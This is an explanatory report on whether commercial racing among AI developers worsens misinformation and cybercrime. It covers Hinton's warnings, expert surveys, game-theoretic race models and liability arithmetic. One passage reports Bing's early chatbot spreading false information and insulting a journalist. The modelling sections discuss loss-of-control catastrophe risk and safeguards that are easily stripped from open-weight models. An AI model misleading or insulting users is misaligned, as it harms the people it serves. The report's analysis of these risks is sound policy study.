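# Does competition between AI developers increase misinformation and cybercrime?

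## What the claim says and where it came from

The claim that competition between AI companies makes misinformation and cybercrime worse reached a wide public on 1 May 2023, when the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton had done some of the founding research on neural networks, the mathematical systems behind today's chatbots. He said Google had been a "proper steward" of its AI until the previous year, careful not to release anything that might cause harm. Then Microsoft threatened Google's main business by adding a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and Google raced to release a similar product. According to SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023), Hinton feared that this competition might be "impossible to stop". He also warned that AI could flood the internet with false photos, videos and text, until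 people would "not be able to know what is true anymore".

Hinton's statement was narrower than the claim people now attach to it. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported that he thought the company had acted responsibly and expected it to be a lot more careful than Microsoft. He spoke of "bad actors" in general, without specifically mentioning fraud or hacking, and he was mostly forecasting. Some press coverage linked the two worries more firmly than he had. TechRadar's *5 Ways the 'Godfather of AI' thinks AI could ruin everything* called him "clearly right" that competition was making companies less cautious, and cited as proof Bard, the chatbot Google had rushed out to compete with Bing.

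### The argument in three links

Researchers use the term *race dynamics* for the pressure Hinton described, in which each developer feels it has to move faster because a rival may get there first. The argument needs three links to connect this pressure to harm such as a pensioner losing her savings.

1. Rivalry makes developers take less care, or release sooner, than they otherwise would.
2. As a result, models reach the public with weaker safeguards or less reliable answers.
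3. As a result, there is more misinformation or cybercrime, or it does more harm.

Google's behavior in early 2023 illustrates the first link. The company had been cautious about who could use its AI. Then, in an internal memo reported by Fortune (2023), it asked one of its AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", the chatbot made by Microsoft's partner OpenAI. One would expect this change of priorities if the first link holds, but it doesn't show that Google skipped any tests. Google said at the time that it was still testing its technology internally to make sure it was safe.

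The second link concerns what the customer receives. A *safeguard* is anything a developer does to keep a model from causing harm, either on its own or through misuse, such as testing it, training it to refuse some requests, monitoring how people use it, or limiting who has access. The standard example is Bard, which TechRadar thought was unready but Google released anyway because Microsoft had already released its own chatbot. But "unready" could mean either inaccurate or poorly protected against misuse, and a chatbot might refuse every criminal request and still get its facts wrong.

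The third link holds only if a model's help brings criminals extra victims or extra money. Suppose a thief asks a model to write to that pensioner, posing as her bank. If the model refuses, he writes the letter himself or tries another model. If it complies, he has five hundred good letters by the afternoon. Whether the extra letters bring in more victims or money depends on spam filters, banks and the pensioner as well as on the model.

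Someone who is 80% confident in each link, given the one before it, should be only about 51% confident in the whole chain. The 80% figure is arbitrary, but the calculation shows why it matters which link a piece of evidence supports. Competition could also cause harm without the second link or any carelessness by developers. It tends to make models cheaper and more capable, which helps the thief even if every safeguard stays as strong as before.

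Two ideas from economics explain why a company that dislikes fraud might still give way to competitive pressure. One is the *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that many harms from AI fall on third parties. Developers may therefore have too little reason to spend money on preventing them. This is a good argument for expecting underinvestment in safety, but it would apply to a monopolist too, since a company without rivals doesn't reimburse scam victims either. The race claim also requires that rivals make the underinvestment worse.

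The other idea is the *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two companies could each spend an extra month on testing, and both would prefer that both do. If each would lose customers by testing while the other ships, both skip the month, and neither gains by going back to testing alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this as a collective-action problem, in which expectations about competitors encourage earlier deployment and less evaluation. It adds that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. If customers leave a company whose product is unreliable, for example, skipping the month is no longer the better choice.

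All three links are claims about a counterfactual, the harm there would have been without the race. AI-assisted fraud could double even if the race claim were false, because a single company in no hurry would also have sold a model that writes convincing letters. Fraud could also fall because banks got better at stopping it, yet still be higher than it would have been if developers had taken their time. A race might also mostly bring forward harm that was coming anyway. Whether an earlier arrival counts as more harm depends on what people would have done with the extra years. If banks and platforms would have used them to prepare, a delay would have helped.

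A related term, *marginal risk*, can mislead. Bengio and colleagues define it as how much a model's release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose, and they note that some companies describe the risk they will tolerate in these terms. But in a race, existing models include those that rivals have just released, so each company could truthfully say that its own release added little risk even if the releases together added a lot.

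*Open-weight models* make the counterfactual even harder to assess. Their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run or alter them. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers cannot recall such a model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it where nobody is monitoring. If one company's well-guarded chatbot refuses to help a criminal, the criminal may be able to use an open-weight model instead. The effect of a leading company's extra care therefore depends partly on what others have already published.

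### Which race, and which harm

People use "AI arms race" for three different contests. The Washington Examiner used "tech arms race" in the headline of *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google to warn of risks* to mean Google, Microsoft and Amazon competing to build the most capable AI. The claim is about this commercial rivalry, particularly among *frontier developers*, the companies building models at or near the highest current level of capability.

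Governments also compete over AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is about this contest, chiefly between the United States and China, and the danger that both would neglect safety to reach superhuman AI first. Regulation can sometimes control a "race to the bottom" inside one country, but that is much harder between sovereign states. Competition between governments and competition between companies also reinforce each other, since critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to foreign competitors. A company can therefore present its own haste as serving the national interest. Still, evidence of a race between the two countries doesn't show that one chatbot maker cut its testing because of another.

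In computer security, "arms race" usually refers to the contest between attackers and defenders. A model that finds a software vulnerability for an attacker can also find it for a defender. Bengio and colleagues call the relative advantage of the two sides the *offence-defence balance*, and they are uncertain which side AI will help more. This contest bears directly on the third link because, if faster releases helped defenders more than attackers, a race between companies could reduce cybercrime, however careless the companies had been.

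A product can also do harm in two ways. Outsiders can misuse it, as the thief does, or it can give false answers by itself. Bing's chatbot became known for false answers in its first weeks, though nobody had set out to deceive anyone. When Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien tried it in early 2023, it complained about news coverage of its tendency to produce false information and then insulted him (GBH, 2023).

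*Misinformation*, meaning false or misleading claims whatever the intent, can come about in both ways. It is usually called *disinformation* when someone spreads it knowingly. *Cybercrime* is crime committed through computers, such as fraud, extortion and data theft, and it comes almost entirely from misuse. (Spying by states uses many of the same tools but has different motives and remedies.) Whether a harm comes from misuse matters for the first link because the commercial incentives differ. A customer who keeps getting wrong answers can move to a rival, so competition might push a company towards more reliable products. The pensioner who receives the forged letter was never the company's customer and so can't put pressure on it by leaving.

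### How the idea developed

People worried about AI misuse before they linked it to competition between developers. In February 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and two dozen co-authors from universities, civil-society groups and OpenAI published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They expected AI to make existing kinds of attack cheaper and therefore more common. Their examples included automated spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim) and propaganda fitted to its audience. They focused mainly on what attackers would be able to do. Rivalry between developers was studied in a separate and more speculative literature, in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already built a mathematical model of a race to advanced AI.

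A year later, in February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any piece of text in plausible English. It published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The episode is often remembered as a false alarm, which may be fair given the evidence on misuse. More relevant to the race claim, OpenAI had no product at stake during those nine months and so had little to lose by waiting, yet two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model before OpenAI released it.

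By March 2023 developers had more to lose by waiting, and an open letter raised both worries together. Its signatories described AI laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race", and asked whether society should let machines fill its information channels with propaganda and untruth. They wanted laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed, according to Metz (2023), in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*. No pause followed. OpenAI had also listed racing as a concern in the safety document it published with GPT-4 that month. Hinton had not signed the letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly while he still worked for Google. His interview appeared about six weeks after the letter.

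He used the logic of the race to explain his own career. "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have," he told Metz, calling this the normal excuse. A developer who believes that has little reason to hold back. But if that reasoning is right, it is also harder to blame any single developer for the result, because the harm would have come anyway.

### Who holds the claim now

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large survey of specialists. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.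 Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

Assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts rated "competitive dynamics" among the five most severe risks. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, level with "weapons and cyberattacks" and just above "false information" at 3.44. The average probability of catastrophe was 16.6% for competitive dynamics, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false information. When the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, the probability for competitive dynamics fell to 7%, one of the largest drops in the study.

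The alleged cause and both alleged effects appear near the top of the survey's list of risks, but this does not show that the 272 experts endorsed the claim. They rated each risk separately, and nobody asked them how much of the misinformation or cybercrime they expected was due to competition. The survey's definition of competitive dynamics already stated that racing increases the risk of "unsafe and error-prone systems", so the first two links were part of the question. The definition also covered companies and "state-like actors" together. The category "weapons and cyberattacks" grouped malware with biological weapons, while fraud and scams, the usual work of cybercriminals, were in a separate category that did not reach the top five.

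The written comments are better evidence of what the experts think about causes. One participant expected market forces to push firms into releasing models even when they knew internally that outsized harm was probable, and compared them with car and chemical makers. Another thought the industry could slow the race fairly easily, for example by founding a jointly owned insurer through which developers would police each other. Saeri and colleagues report that experts named race pressures and first-mover advantages as factors behind the most severe risks. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, told MIT Sloan that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", which is close to the general form of the claim. The panel may be more worried than most, because some participants nominated themselves and, as the authors note, specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities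 than skilled forecasters do.

Concern about the harms themselves extends well beyond this panel. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers, conducted in the summer of 2024, before the later jumps in capability. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 77% were concerned about misinformation and fake news and 59% about increases in cybercrime, although 54% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. In an older survey of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that more than half thought substantial or extreme concern about misinformation was warranted. The Institute for Security and Technology polled American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Of those, 72% put misuse by adversaries among the top three threats from AI, and automated disinformation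 came second. All of these people were worried about the third link's outcome, but someone can share that worry without thinking that competition contributes to it.

Bengio and colleagues come closest to an official statement of the argument, which they make cautiously. They write that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", and that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. They present this first link in the argument as an incentive, not as observed behavior. They judge that criminals are already using AI for scams and cyberattacks, though systematic data on how often is scarce, and that the use of AI for manipulation is documented "but not yet widespread". Their evidence ends in December 2025, so this last judgement is a year old in a field that changes quickly. They do not estimate how much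 of the harm is due to competition between developers.

Companies say similar things, at least about one another. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes the publisher Wolters Kluwer warning that some vendors may be "tempted to cut corners".

Sceptics mostly dispute the later links. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown, because false content was never scarce and few people want it or see it, which limits its effect. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, hold that a model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, so the useful defences lie outside the model, such as in email filters, however careful the developer was. Reservations about the first link are milder. *Falling Behind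 Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) summarises earlier behavioural research as showing that competitive pressure can encourage riskier behaviour, but that the effect is "context-dependent".

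## Models of why competing developers take less care

Theorists model the first link, from competition to carelessness, as a game. They list the players, their choices and what each stands to gain or lose, and then look for an equilibrium. The results follow from the model's assumptions, so they can't establish that any actual company behaves that way.

In nearly all of these games, the harm is a single disaster that ruins every developer at once. None of them includes scammers or false news stories, so they address only whether competition makes developers less careful, not whether less care leads to more misinformation or cybercrime.

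### Skill, safety and enmity

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Safety in this model protects everyone, but it slows down the team that provides it.

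A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill ranges from 0 to µ, so a higher µ means that skill matters more. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so at µ = 2 the gap in skill between the best and worst possible teams is twice the most a team can gain by being reckless.

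In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A laboratory can be in this position even if it knows its budget and staff exactly, because it may have little idea how hard the problem is. Every team then chooses the same safety level s and wins with probability 1/n. One team could instead reduce its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, because it gets s instead of s(1 − e). The expected gain is εse/µ.
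- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and it has now added ε to the chance that its victory ends in disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss cancel, which gives

s = µ/(en)

as long as µ is below en. If µ is en or more, every team chooses total safety. So safety falls as enmity rises or as teams join, and it rises with the importance of skill. The effect of extra teams comes entirely from the loss side. A sixth competitor doesn't make a trimmed precaution buy any more speed, but it makes each team less likely to be the winner whose precautions matter.

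With enmity e = 1 and µ = 2, two teams choose a safety level of s = 1 and never cause a disaster. Five teams choose s = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the five teams had half as much enmity, they would choose s = 0.8 and the risk would drop to 20%.

The formulas for better-informed teams are longer, but they are easy to interpret at e = 1. A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety equal to that capability divided by n, up to a maximum of 1, which is total safety. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins and sets its safety equal to its lead over the runner-up, again up to 1. If it chose more safety than that, the runner-up could overtake it by cutting its own. The risks of disaster at e = 1 and µ = 2 are as follows.

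| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.60 |
| Its own capability | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.42 | 0.67 |

Armstrong and colleagues found that development was always safest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak, and so will probably lose, has little reason to take precautions, since the extra danger only matters if it wins. Slightly stronger teams must then reduce their own precautions to stay ahead of it. When all capabilities are public, close races are the dangerous ones, because a leader who is only 0.1 ahead can keep its lead only by limiting its precautions to 0.1. Making capabilities public can still be safer than letting each team know only its own, if enmity between teams is low and skill matters little.

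Adding teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. So this model, which people often cite for the danger of crowded races, doesn't imply that an extra competitor always means less care.

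### Firms that would stop if their rivals did

Teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't react to one another, but AI companies watch each other. Some of their leaders also say they would slow down if everyone did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said something like this at Davos in January 2026. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked why firms that would prefer to slow down together might race anyway.

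In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development can also cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes, depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and it falls to zero once both firms have stopped.

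Early on, the hazard is small compared with the growth in profits, and each firm keeps going whatever the other does. Once the hazard catches up with the growth in profits, each firm would rather stop, provided the other does too.

If each firm sees at once when the other has stopped, both manage to stop. A firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and will have no reason to carry on alone. The firms develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would go if it believed its rival would develop no further. The distance between these two bounds depends on how the firms divide profits. In an example based on a textbook market where firms compete through the quantities they sell, a monopolist stops after 0.51 units of development and competitors stop by 0.59. In another, where better technology wins a larger share of a prize, the bounds are about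 1.9 and 3.5 for one set of illustrative numbers. Competition may therefore push the technology a little too far or much too far, and we can't tell which from the model alone.

The outcome changes if news of a stop arrives only after a random delay. Until the news arrives, the profits of the firm that stopped shrink as its rival improves, and the firm remains exposed to the disaster because the rival is still developing. If the delay is long enough, stopping alone isn't worth it at any date. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, and disaster is certain to arrive eventually. Fudenberg and Koh stress that this is the worst equilibrium, and that there are others in which both firms stop.

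The delay has to be very long, though. In the numerical example, a disaster strikes after an average of one unit of time if the firms keep racing, and racing forever could sustain itself only if the average delay exceeded fifteen units. So two firms that know each other to be rational could cooperate even with quite poor monitoring.

Distrust does more damage. In a further version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be of a kind that never stops. The race can then end if both firms stop at an agreed moment, or if one stops first and hopes that the other follows. Better monitoring gives each firm more reason to break an agreement to stop together, because it loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. But better monitoring also makes stopping first less dangerous, because a rational rival will follow sooner.

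This is why better monitoring can first hurt and then help. In the same numerical example, suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the rational kind. The firms can still stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile and the firms can coordinate again. If this applies to real companies, a partial improvement in monitoring could be worse than none, although nobody knows where on this scale they would be.

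A permanent stop is a strong assumption, and Fudenberg and Koh dropped it two months later in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). In this model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from zero to a maximum of one. Safety knowledge advances on its own at a fixed speed g, which is between zero and one. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle, but danger grows once capability exceeds that level. Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which in the long run means moving together at speed g.

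The firms' choices depend on the effective hazard, a number that summarizes how dangerous it is to race from the safe level. The rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits is α, and the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them is β. There are three regions.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Two firms that race together grow faster than two that pace, and the danger is too small to outweigh the difference.
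- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Inside this region both firms would prefer to pace, but neither gains by slowing down against a rival that always races.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. The danger is now so great that a leading firm gains by easing off for a while even if its rival never does.

In the middle region, firms may keep racing to avoid a very small loss. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival races earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the hazard is greater and firms are more patient. It is harder to sustain when firms keep new models internal before releasing them, because a firm can then secretly speed up and build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In that case, pacing survives in the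 middle region only if the delay before release is short, but at high hazard it survives any delay.

This result and the earlier one, that information is dangerous, concern different sorts of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn one another's strength before making a single choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing while they can still respond. A rule requiring companies to disclose how capable their unreleased AI systems are would provide both sorts of information, so we can't tell from these models whether it would help.

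It is also uncertain that greater danger makes firms more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion with a model of when to deploy a risky technology, in which a higher risk of catastrophe widens the gap between when rivals deploy and when deployment would be best for society. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also find that greater danger makes firms race for longer if they assume that the danger persists after firms stop, because a firm that already faces a severe background risk has less future to protect.

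### How much a common rule would change

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how large the effect of competition might be, which the work above does not do. The estimates cover the "takeoff period", the time between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Gan models three firms that divide their computing power among research into better AI, safety research and serving customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so each firm decides only how much to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any firm destroys the stakes of all three. The firms compete for a commercial prize, and a firm that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. Slower research is safer because safety knowledge has more time to build up.

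Firms that chose a common speed to maximise their joint profits would accept a month of delay if it lowered the total hazard by at least 0.25%, the monthly rate at which they discount the future. A firm racing on its own would require a reduction of at least 8.3%, for three reasons.

- It discounts the future at the same 0.25%.
- It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, because the other firms bear the rest. This externality adds 0.50%.
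- It would lose ground in the contest for the prize, which adds 7.5%.

Gan compares the resulting race with several alternatives.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate firms, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
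| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

All the numbers in the first row are assumptions, and Gan says the inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the 50%. He then set the strength of the contest so that racing firms would choose that share. The model is therefore better read as a calculation of how strong the contest would have to be to make firms go this fast, and of what a common rule would then change. It is not evidence that competition does make them go this fast.

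The split between the contest and the shared hazard also depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If Gan first makes each firm count all the hazard its own research adds, removing the contest closes only 39%. The average is 65%. With an assumed catastrophe risk of 25% instead of 75%, the three figures fall to 69%, 20% and 44%. Both forces matter in this model because they multiply each other, and which one looks more important depends on inputs that nobody has measured.

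One firm's restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe fairly little. If a single firm cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three firms.

In Gan's model, firms would slow to the same pace as under a common rule if they all open-sourced their capability findings immediately. No firm could get ahead, and each firm's research would advance all the others, so each would face all the danger it created. Gan notes that firms actually release their work late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. The danger in his model is a loss of control over AI, so the result doesn't cover what scammers might do with published work.

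Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 under which companies audit their safety controls. He finds that the accord doesn't slow the race, because each firm still gains as much from speeding up. Audits could lower the risk, however, if they made companies invest more in safety. Raising every firm's safety share from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, even though the firms respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. Adding a common rule on speed to the 25% safety share would cut the chance of catastrophe to 4%.

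### More firms and longer races

In most of these models, a race is more dangerous when more firms compete. In Gan's model, two firms spend 11% of their computing power on research and face a 53% risk of catastrophe, while four firms go as fast as they can and face an 81% risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms in this model shift resources from safety to speed.

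They also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. This could explain how company leaders can sincerely warn about a technology while spending billions to build it, though simpler causes, such as overconfidence, could too.

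In the model, extra resources for each firm always speed up AGI, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on whether there are more or fewer competitors than the same critical number. With few competitors, a richer firm may be able to afford more safety as well as more speed. If so, limits on computing power could increase the risk in a concentrated market.

The models differ on whether rivals slow down when one firm does. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer course should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. When one of three firms slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is more than three times what each firm would keep without winning it, and speed up if the prize is smaller than that.

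All the firms in the models so far calculate their best move. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues instead used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well. They used a model because data on the race itself were not easily available. In their model, developers need a certain number of steps to reach a final prize, and they earn smaller amounts along the way. Careful developers pay for precautions at each step, while careless ones move faster but risk a setback in which they lose everything they have earned.

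In a short race, where the final prize is much larger than any earlier income, the outcome depends on how likely the setback is. Suppose careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones.

- If the chance of a setback is above 78%, careful behaviour spreads, and it is also best for the developers as a group.
- Between 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads although the group would do better if everyone were careful.
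- Below 33%, carelessness spreads and the group is better off for it.

At the lower cutoff, the chance of a setback is one-third. If everyone is careless, they all collect 1.5 times as fast, but the risk of losing everything to a setback exactly cancels the extra speed.

Only the middle range is a race to the bottom in the usual sense. It widens when more than two teams compete, because a larger group is more likely to contain a careless team that wins. In a long race, where steady income matters more than the distant prize, careful developers do better, including those who are careful only as long as their rivals are. Too much caution can also lower the developers' average earnings. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes a follow-up in which punishing all unsafe conduct in a short race sometimes suppresses innovation that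 would have raised those earnings, though such innovation could still be bad for everyone else. Han has since helped to test a similar race on human players, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

### What survives when the assumptions change

The conclusions of these models depend heavily on three assumptions. One is that the winner takes all, or nearly all, of the rewards. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), existing models focus largely on such contests, and developers need not race where institutions favour cooperation, for instance through joint safety testing or an agreement to share extraordinary profits. The assumption does not fit today's market well, because several AI companies earn money from their models at once and customers can switch between them.

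Relaxing the winner-takes-all assumption weakens the race but usually doesn't end it. In the 2013 model, lower enmity amounts to a better consolation prize, and halving enmity cut the risk with five teams from 60% to 20%. When Gan makes the contest half as sensitive to arrival dates, the share of computing power used for research falls from 50% to 8%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%, which is still far above the 6% under a common rule. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the two firms earn profits throughout and there is no final prize, yet they can still race to disaster. The main exception is the long races modelled by Han and colleagues. So the claim that rivalry makes developers hurry holds up fairly well without a winner-takes-all prize, but estimates of the size of the effect depend on that assumption.

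The assumption that safety always slows a team down matters more. In the 2013 model, each unit of safety takes a full unit off a team's score. If it took off only k units, dividing every score by k would leave the ranking unchanged, so the game would be equivalent to the original with µ/k in place of µ. For five teams with e = 1, µ = 2 and no information, reducing k from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%. At k = 0.4 or below, the risk is zero. If precautions don't slow a team down, or if they speed it up, the race gives no team a reason to skip them.

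Competition probably encourages some precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and that fierce competition should encourage considerable spending to prevent many kinds of accident. In principle, a race can produce too much investment in safety as well as too little, depending on how profitable that investment is compared with other research. The paper also argues, however, that leading AI companies neglect forward-looking research into rare catastrophes because the race keeps them focused on short-term goals. The claim that competition reduces care is therefore most plausible for precautions that delay a release and that customers wouldn't notice.

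The newer models avoid this problem by leaving out the choice of how careful to be. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety advances by itself. Gan fixes each firm's safety share, and the firms in *Racing to Ruin* choose only when to stop. These three models support the part of the first link about rivals releasing sooner than they otherwise would. The theoretical support for the claim that rivals also take less care comes from Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Han and colleagues, who all assume a trade-off between care and speed.

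The last assumption is that a single disaster ruins everyone. Making the damage private changes the results less than one might expect. Han and colleagues found the same zones in short races whether a setback hit only the careless developer or all developers. In long races, developers were more willing to take risks when the damage was shared. In the 2013 model at full enmity, a losing team gets nothing whether the winner succeeds or causes a disaster, so sharing the damage doesn't affect a team's choice.

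Holding developers responsible for more of the damage reduces the pressure to take less care but doesn't remove it. When each firm in Gan's model counts all the hazard its research adds to the industry, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%. Competition for the prize keeps the risk well above the 6% under the common rule. In all these variants, the developer still loses something when things go wrong, whereas the harm from a forged letter can fall entirely on outsiders.

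## Why misinformation and cybercrime differ from a shared catastrophe

Fraud and false news usually cost the developer far less than a disaster that ruins everyone, and a simple inequality shows what difference this makes. Suppose that loosening a safeguard brings a developer a gain of B and causes total harm of H, and that the developer itself bears a share a of that harm. It loosens the safeguard if

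B > aH

but society as a whole loses whenever H > B. With B = 10 and H = 50, society ends up 40 worse off. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm weighs its gain of 10 against a loss of 5, and loosens the safeguard. If it bore three-tenths, it would face a loss of 15 and leave the safeguard alone. The decision flips at a = B/H, which is 0.2 here.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar formula for firms that deploy AI rather than develop it. A security breach costs outsiders e times what it costs the firm, so the firm bears 1/(1 + e) of the total. A share of a tenth means outsiders lose nine times as much as the firm. In a shared catastrophe, the developer's share is usually larger. For instance, each of the three firms in Gan's model counts a third of the hazard it creates. That share would be enough for a developer to keep the safeguard in this example.

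### Where rivalry comes in

Even a monopolist gains from loosening a safeguard, because it spends less on monitoring and annoys fewer honest users with refusals. Competition increases the gain, because annoyed users can leave for a rival. Suppose the gain is 4 for a monopolist and 10 for a company with competitors, and the harm is still 50. The monopolist loosens the safeguard if its share of the harm is below 0.08, and the company with competitors does so if its share is below 0.2. Competition therefore changes the decision only if the share is between 0.08 and 0.2.

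The usual reason to worry about fraud is that developers bear almost none of the harm, but this also weakens the claim that competition increases it. If their share is close to zero, a monopolist would have loosened most of the same safeguards, and competition would be to blame only for loosening those that a monopolist could keep at almost no cost.

But rivalry makes the trade-off worse for society. If 6 of the company's gain of 10 comes from customers it took from a competitor, the competitor loses 6, and the two companies together gain only 4.

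### Making developers bear more of the harm

Liability, fines and loss of reputation all raise the right-hand side of the inequality. If courts made a developer pay for all the fraud its model assisted, *a* would be 1 and the developer would weigh the same harm as society does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that nobody can make an actor pay for a harm without tracing the harm to that actor. Nothing in a forged letter identifies the chatbot that wrote it. If investigators can trace only one letter in ten, *a* falls back to 0.1, and the developer in the example still loosens the safeguard.

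Misinformation is even harder to charge companies for. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says its harms include the work of correcting decisions based on false answers and the time and money people spend verifying answers before they use them. Hardly anyone would sue over losing half an hour. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse or delayed, as these often are.

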